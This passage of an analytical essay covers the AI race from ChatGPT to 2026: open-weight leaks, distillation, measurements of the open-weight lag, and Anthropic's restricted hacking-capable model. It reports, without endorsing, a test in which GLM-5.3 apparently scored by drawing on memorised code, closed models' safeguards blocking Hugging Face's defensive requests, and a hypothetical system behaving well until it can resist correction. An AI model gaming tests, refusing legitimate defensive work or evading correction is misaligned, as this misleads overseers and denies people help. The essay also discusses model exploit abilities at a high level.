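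The delay is good evidence of Anthropic's intentions, because it was expensive. It is less clear whether the delay could have worked as a signal to competitors in 2022. A company's restraint can reassure competitors only if they know it has something worth holding back, and knowing this may encourage them to build the same thing. Amodei said that a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were.

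The delay also protected the world only until another company launched, and Anthropic had no control over when that would happen.

### Did ChatGPT cause the race?

The laboratories were competing well before November 2022. By then, developers had built at least 12 models comparable to GPT-3, and some were close to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's best public model. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 answered 70.0 per cent of questions correctly and Google's U-PaLM answered 70.7 per cent. The two companies' models also scored nearly the same on a set of school mathematics problems, though GPT-3.5 was much better at programming.

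Other developers had chatbots too, including Google's LaMDA and Anthropic's Claude. When ChatGPT launched, The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* mentioned that DeepMind had recently introduced Sparrow, which was also trained with human feedback.

Google and Anthropic had shown that they could launch a product like ChatGPT, but not that they soon would. Google had kept LaMDA from the general public for a year and a half, and Anthropic was deliberately waiting. Without ChatGPT, the company most likely to start the race was OpenAI itself, which already had GPT-4.

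In January 2023, in the discussion below his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that ChatGPT had such a large effect because language models were much better than people realised. He thought people would have found this out eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He was replying to a critic who had written that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano had helped to develop RLHF, so he had an interest in the answer. He accepted that the decision to launch ChatGPT might have been "really destructive", but not that it deserved the blame for the whole $10 billion.

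The critic defended the figure by estimating total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. This total might vary by half from year to year, and new products might explain half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT was by far the biggest AI product in years, so the critic thought it could easily account for $10 billion of that.

Christiano then agreed that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that this would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he estimated that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had brought AGI one to four weeks closer. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the new money was three to five times as likely to speed up AGI as ordinary AI investment, and that there was a small chance of a much larger effect on the race.

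Both estimates depend on the total, which another participant thought was far too high. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, each would have to hire about 55,000 people, when they had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees. This participant thought a combined $50 billion for all the major companies was more realistic. An extra $10 billion would then be 20 per cent of their spending. If Christiano's one to two weeks grew in proportion, the effect would be about eight to ten weeks, which is within the critic's range. In practice the effect would probably grow more slowly, since companies cannot hire good researchers as fast as they can raise money.

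Christiano's estimate of weeks and Amodei's of a "few months" can both be right, because Amodei was talking about how much later the public race began and Christiano about how much later AGI would arrive. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the race had started then, and this had delayed AGI by one to four weeks, each week of delay in the race would have delayed AGI by about half a day to two days.

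The critic also argued that hardly anyone except OpenAI could have made a chatbot good enough to sell. The critic knew of no laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF training, apart from Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI. When Microsoft's chatbot began threatening people, the critic took it as confirmation, because another commenter had guessed that Microsoft had used a simpler method. But DeepMind had trained Sparrow with human feedback before ChatGPT came out, which counts against the critic's view.

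A few weeks' difference in timing matters less to the single-project plan than the number of competitors. The number of competitors was also the critic's main worry, and Christiano suggested that it was probably the more important effect. The critic feared that Microsoft and Google would be less careful than the independent laboratories and would make regulation harder. Another commenter thought large companies might welcome rules that were expensive for their smaller rivals, and that a series of disruptive products could make the public more willing to support regulation.

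A commenter on an online forum suggested that the influence ran the other way, from Claude to ChatGPT, and that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. The commenter gave this only about a 30 per cent chance, and the press account that Willison quotes mentions Stable Diffusion as the outside influence. If the conjecture were true, Anthropic would have helped to start the race it was trying to prevent, even though it had released nothing.

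The competition to build better language models was already under way when ChatGPT launched, and without it a similar public shock would probably have come within months. But the launch appears to have brought more money and more companies into the competition sooner, and withdrawing the product could not have reversed that.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

Altman explained the reasoning behind OpenAI's releases in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023. He argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. If developers release a series of increasingly powerful systems, people can see what is happening, institutions can adapt, and governments can write rules while mistakes still do little harm. A secret project would not give the world this chance to adapt. Altman wanted to avoid a situation where developers have only "one shot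 to get it right", which Yudkowsky considered unavoidable.

Altman also argued that safety research needs capable models to work on, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable ones. He expected experts to be wrong about a new technology, as most had been so far, so he distrusted untested plans. In a 2024 talk at Stanford (STVP, *Responsible AI Deployment*, 2024), he said more capable models would require even more gradual deployment and closer attention to how people use them.

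GPT-4 provides some support for this. OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations that users had marked as false and used them to train GPT-4 to make fewer factual errors. A secret project, with no public users, would have had to invent such conversations. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content.

But users could notice these everyday faults, and OpenAI could correct them in the next version. Public testing is much less useful against a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction.

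In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander agreed that gradual change was valuable but denied that OpenAI was practising it. He argued that a company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them.

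Alexander's main complaint was that popular chatbots "burn timeline", using up the years that alignment researchers have left, even if the chatbots are harmless. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Taken literally, the change cut the time for alignment research from twenty years to eight, though he suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

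He also tried to make better arguments for OpenAI than the ones it had published. Suppose a careful developer is two years ahead. It could stop now and spend two years studying weak models, or it could keep its lead and spend the last two years before dangerous AI arrives studying more relevant ones. The second choice looks better, so the developer should hurry now to slow down later. This is the reasoning of the single-project plan, adapted to a company that sells its models.

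Alexander's second argument was that if researchers found efficient algorithms early, later progress would depend on buying more chips, which is slow and easy for others to notice. If they held back, an advanced AI might find those algorithms by itself and improve suddenly. His third was that faster progress now might produce a frightening but limited accident years before the real danger, giving governments time to respond.

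He doubted all three. The first works only if the developer keeps its lead, and he pointed out that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within a few months of OpenAI. Cottier's dates show a longer lead, with DeepMind 7 months behind the GPT-3 paper and Meta 20, but both gaps are shorter than the two years in the example. Alignment researchers also told Alexander that they already had more than enough to study in existing models. Every version of the plan also relies on companies that are rushing now to slow down later, when their products are worth much more.

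Altman promised that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. Less than three weeks later, the company published the forecasters' prediction that a delay would reduce acceleration, and launched GPT-4 on the same day. OpenAI may have judged that the benefits were still greater, but Altman had not said how it would decide this, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the promise applied.

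## Open weights and the copying of released models, 2023–2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the weights and nearly all of its methods private. Other developers still had four ways to get similar abilities. They could get the weights of a comparable model through a leak or a public release, train their own model on a rival model's answers, use published work to infer how the rival model was built, or hire people who had helped build it. Developers used all four over the next three years, and by 2026 the best open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones.

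### Leaked and published weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It reported that the version with 13 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 on most tests, at less than a tenth of the size. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta reviewed applications case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, which let anyone download them. Within days, hobbyists had the smallest version running on a laptop.

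This fell far short of the closure Yudkowsky had asked for in 2017. Meta had sent the files to many outside researchers, so it could keep control of them only if none of those researchers shared them.

Meta could not undo the leak, because deleting its own files would not have removed other people's copies. Users can also remove the safeguards from weights they have downloaded. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, calls the resulting risk "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities. It also says users benefit because they can keep their data private and because the developer cannot change or withdraw a model they rely on.

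In July 2023 Meta deliberately published the next version, Llama 2. The research firm SemiAnalysis considers the largest Llama 2 the first open model to approach the frontier.

### Distillation through an API

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, distilled its own model R1 by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on R1's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the results on a mathematics competition (AIME), an easier set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process each word or part of a word.

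| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much a student model seems to have learned from its teacher depends heavily on the test. The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95 per cent of its teacher's score on MATH but only 70 per cent on AIME, which has harder problems, so testing it only on MATH would overstate how much it had copied.

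In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its chatbot, Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was distilling OpenAI's models. Both companies compete with the developers they accused. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

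The amount of text involved was probably large enough to matter. A developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. But it doubts that distillation alone can produce strong reasoning, since a model also has to practise on problems and learn from its own mistakes.

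Developers have little legal protection. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises a review by the research firm RedMonk, which found that developers complain of broken terms of service instead of copyright infringement, partly because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot published its model Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its own accusations of distillation and hinted at sanctions or a ban on American companies using Chinese models. NVIDIA's chief executive then posted an open letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it by the end of that week.

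A developer can make distillation harder by looking for suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning. It can prevent distillation completely only by keeping outsiders away from the model, which would leave it with nothing to sell. This is Hanson's funding problem again, because the sales that pay for the next model also supply competitors with training material.

### R1 and the approach behind o1

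OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many times and gets a reward for success. It did not publish the details of the training, and it hid most of o1's reasoning from users.

According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement. R1 worked in the same general way as OpenAI's model. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper explaining the training, and its chatbot showed users the full reasoning.

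The central method is simple enough to describe in a few lines. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward r, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the reasoning in the right answers more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Because the answers are compared with each other, the developer does not have to train a second large model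 to judge them.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Several other laboratories also produced reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one had shown it was possible. As an earlier example, it cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

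R1 suggests that keeping a recipe secret gains little time once competitors know the result and the general idea. It is weaker evidence about how long the work takes, because DeepSeek may have started before September 2024, and OpenAI had o1 for some time before announcing it.

R1 also made other companies more willing to release model weights. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. According to Understanding AI, R1 set off a revival of open-weight work in China, and Alibaba's Qwen replaced Meta's Llama as the leading open family.

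### Researchers who change employers

Two of the researchers who wrote Meta's LLaMA paper, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left to found Mistral in April 2023 with Arthur Mensch, who had worked at DeepMind. SemiAnalysis calls the departures from Meta's laboratory the "Mistral exodus". Five months later, Mistral released Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters. It scores 111 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 104 for Falcon-40B, a model nearly six times as large that a research institute in Abu Dhabi had released in May.

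People who have trained a large model know which experiments failed, which settings made a training run collapse and how to recover from a collapse. Developers rarely publish any of this. How much it helped Mistral is unclear, since its founders could also draw on published papers, but few new teams could have built a competitive model in five months without such experience.

Researchers also move to the leading companies. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. Epoch AI calculates that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. So the companies with the most money probably gain more experienced researchers than they lose, but those who leave still remember what they learned.

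### Measuring the open-weight lag

Outsiders waited 23 months after the GPT-3 paper for the weights of a comparable model. Recent measurements of this wait range from two to ten months, depending on what is compared and how.

AISI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in hacking ability. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that normally require more than ten years' security experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

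AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such networks and none has human defenders. Together, the tests gave a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

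The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was worse at the task, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and that it was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In August Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3. Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

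Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading model in general ability by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. This standard was generous, because Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results to allow for uncertainty and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When the open model had to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

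Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how the two standards differ. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so by the stricter standard Kimi was at least five months behind. But both scores are uncertain by several points, so by the generous standard Kimi could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro and with somewhat later models.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months, based on data up to 1 September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It compared the length of task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued,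 open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

The most recent figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026 he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. His scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose *开放权重模型比较* ("Comparison of open-weight models") explains that they are estimates from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates question difficulty and model ability together.

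| Measurement | Period or model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open models of January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| Mozilla | Up to September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

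### Why the figures differ

Some of the differences come from when the gap is measured. AISI compared release dates, while Epoch averaged over every day, including the weeks when developers of open models had nothing new and the gap was growing. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker from June 2026, also used release dates and put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind the closed model with the same general score. If no better open model had appeared for the next three months, users of open weights would have been more than six months behind by then.

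The choice of test matters at least as much. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, on a set of tasks that involve attacking the Chrome browser's code, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 56. A difference of six could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so this test suggests a lag of about four months, while Barry's broader index gives six to seven for the same model. GLM-5.3 also completed three of 13 simulated attacks run by the security company Irregular. Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress beginning with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so on this test the lag might be as long as eight months.

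Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Code that the model had memorised contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorised the original program can spot the change, so a high score may not show that it is good at finding new flaws. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so it is unclear how much this distorts the gap between open and closed models.

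Epoch AI thinks its estimate probably understates the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Epoch also cannot score models that companies never release.

The trend is unclear. In AISI's tests, the gap in hacking shrank between 2025 and the middle of 2026, but Epoch's average gap in general ability grew slightly, from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. In November, Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation. By then Claude Fable 5.2 led the best Chinese model by 65 points to 47 on another index from Artificial Analysis, though some of that gap came from the company's recent changes to the index's tests.

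These figures measure how long the public waits to download an equal model, not the lead time that the single-project plan depends on. Another company with a closed model may catch up much sooner. The figures also start from the leader's release, although the leader has usually been using the model for a while by then. If a company tests a model for two months before launch and the open-weight lag is four months, it has the model for six months before anyone can download an equal. A company would still have to test in private for five months or more to get the year that Yudkowsky thought the safety work would take, unless the lag was at the top of AISI's range for 2025.

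### Compute and the number of frontier developers

Downloading a model lets someone use it, but doesn't give them the means to train the next one. Kimi K3, for example, doesn't come with the training data or computers Moonshot used to make it. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla counted came with enough information about training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

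Many people cannot run the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of NVIDIA's most advanced chips, or 64 or more accelerators in the configuration listed by Mozilla, which describes such a model as open but not runnable by most of the people who have it. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the best open model overall, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Most users therefore rent open models from companies that own the hardware. Those companies could refuse a customer, but a government or a large criminal group could buy its own hardware.

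Training costs far more. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could make up the difference by using it more efficiently, and considered three ways of doing so:

- It could invent better methods. But testing a new method takes computing power, and the richest companies also hire many of the best researchers.
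- It could copy the leaders' methods. The leaders can copy it too, especially if it publishes its models. Even a developer that learned a new method on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months for the training run, while the leader moved on.
- It could distil the leaders' models. Epoch thought this was the most useful of the three, but probably not enough to cover a tenfold gap.

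Epoch concluded that these developers can follow closely but probably cannot take the lead, though it did not rule this out if someone made a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. It quoted Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Tom's Hardware later cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

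There are few frontier developers, but more than one. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, counts four substantial providers of closed models and describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up". In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, four closely matched rivals are enough to make the winner take large risks. Open weights could add to the pressure by taking away income that the leaders earn from older models and need to pay for new ones.

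The lag also affects how far the leaders think they can slow down. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian (2026) asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Several told her that the United States should first widen its lead through stricter export controls and more protection against distillation. Qian argued that fear of China distorts the question, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

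### Limits on an open release

A developer that publishes weights can still choose when and on what terms. In August 2026, Z.ai let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. By September, anyone could download it. According to @IT's summary of the RedMonk review, the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has been growing. Meta published Llama 2's weights the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to publish Llama 3.1's. RedMonk thought the reasons for waiting were becoming more commercial and less about safety.

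Licences can restrict what people may do with the weights. Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to its earlier K2, according to @IT. Alibaba published a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the permissive Apache licence, but its licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter version limits commercial use. Companies that can be sued have reason to follow such terms, but a criminal who has downloaded the weights can ignore them.

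### Lambert's reassessment

In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert, a longtime supporter of open models, wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April. He cited GLM-5.3, which he considered about as dangerous. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign that much had changed.

A few weeks later, developers disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, including PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. People began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier writing. He largely stood by it but admitted he was nervous and noted that he is not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry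 handles software. He also wished he had given more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting a catastrophe.

Lambert stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. He discussed a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have to put such a site online and get people to visit. But the test also shows that defenders may have little time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

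Open models also help defenders. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, it asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a GLM model instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence which stops one attack can protect against millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

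Black October does little to refute Lambert's original claim, because it was mainly a wave of disclosures, and developers were already building fixes. GLM-5.3 also does little to support his claim about April, because attackers who downloaded it in September faced software that defenders had been repairing for months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that selected companies used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software between April and August. If Anthropic had lost the Mythos Preview weights in April, attackers would have started using the model on the same day as defenders.

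## Restricted and unreleased models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but declined to release it publicly, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 seven years earlier. Anthropic gave the model only to organisations that would use it for defence. In some ways, a leading developer keeping its best model from the public resembled the old plan for a single careful project to control advanced AI in secret.

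### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, explained the decision. AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Anthropic expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have the same ability soon. In the previous few weeks, it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

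Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to offer models of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access program" because what people can do with the model depends on who they are.

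Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The first partners had already found so many serious flaws that finding them was now faster than confirming them, telling the software's maintainers, writing fixes and getting those fixes to users. The value of this kind of head start is therefore limited by how much defenders can repair before it ends.

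### How large the jump was

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Other sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many hacking tests and that its public launch had not led to a catastrophe.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities, because an attacker needs both and a model can improve at one without the other.

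The evidence of a jump in exploiting flaws is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure this ability, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend that models had followed since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's closest rival, was about three months ahead. Since the two models came out within weeks of each other, GPT-5.5 was between three and four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview.

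The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Compared with their 2025 baseline, 21 notable organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April and 262 per cent more in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for an enormous amount of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that its maintainers had already searched with several other AI tools.

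Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. These advantages may matter a great deal in practice because they save time for the people who check the reports.

AISI had also tested the model on its simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The network had no human defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

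### Outsiders with access from the first day

Before Anthropic announced the model, a security lapse left details about it in a public database, and Fortune magazine reported that the model existed.

A more serious failure followed on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) describes how a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model that day through the environment of one of Anthropic's outside vendors. By the time Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, they had been using the model regularly, though reportedly not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond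 the vendor's environment.

David Lindner, a security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, was not surprised. He thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each new partner made a leak more likely. If, for example, 3,000 people had access and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95 per cent. Lindner also said that if a random online forum had got in, China must already have done so, but he offered no evidence for this.

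The outsiders got access to the running model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not get its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it knew about them.

Yudkowsky's 2017 memo had called for a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks. Project Glasswing could not have worked that way, because its purpose was to let other organisations use the model on their own code, which required Anthropic to trust more people as it helped more defenders.

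### How long Anthropic was alone

A competitor's model came close to Mythos within weeks. On 30 April AISI published its results for GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks. Willison (2026) noted the same day that GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone and that AISI had found it comparable to Mythos.

This comparison was a little unfair to Anthropic, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview and the Glasswing partners had a stronger one. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed the network in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer version also completed a second simulated network that no other model had completed. But with only ten attempts, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes on the first network about a quarter of the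 time. Epoch AI's index draws on many more tasks, so it is better evidence that Mythos Preview was still ahead.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview; outsiders gain access the same day | – |
| 30 April | AISI reports similar results for GPT-5.5, which is open to the public | 23 days |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards | 9 weeks |
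| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol does better than Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test | About 3 months |
| 23 July | The open-weight Kimi K3 completes AISI's network once, but is still clearly weaker | 15 weeks |
| August | GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview on one set of tasks, shortly before its weights become public | About 4 months |

By July a competitor had overtaken Anthropic on this measure. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on AISI's simulated network, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

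Open-weight models took longer, and it is not clear that any has fully caught up. AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company published the weights. TechInformed confirms the release. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the network in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Even the early version of Mythos Preview had averaged 22. On a separate test with 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

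GLM-5.3 nearly equalled Mythos Preview in the Chrome tests described earlier. But by late November AISI had not published a test of any open-weight model newer than Kimi K3 on its simulated network, so nobody can say when one matched Mythos Preview's score there. The newest open models may also be weaker at hacking than their developers could have made them. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot left hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

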